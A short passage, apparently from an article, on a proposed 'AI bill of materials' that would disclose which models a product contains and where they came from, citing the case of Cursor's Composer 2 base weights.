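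Their proposed "AI bill of materials" would tell buyers which models a product contains and where those models originated, which would be useful whatever the country. Before the discovery about Composer 2, a Cursor customer filling in Kemmerer's matrix could not have known what to write in the row for the base weights.
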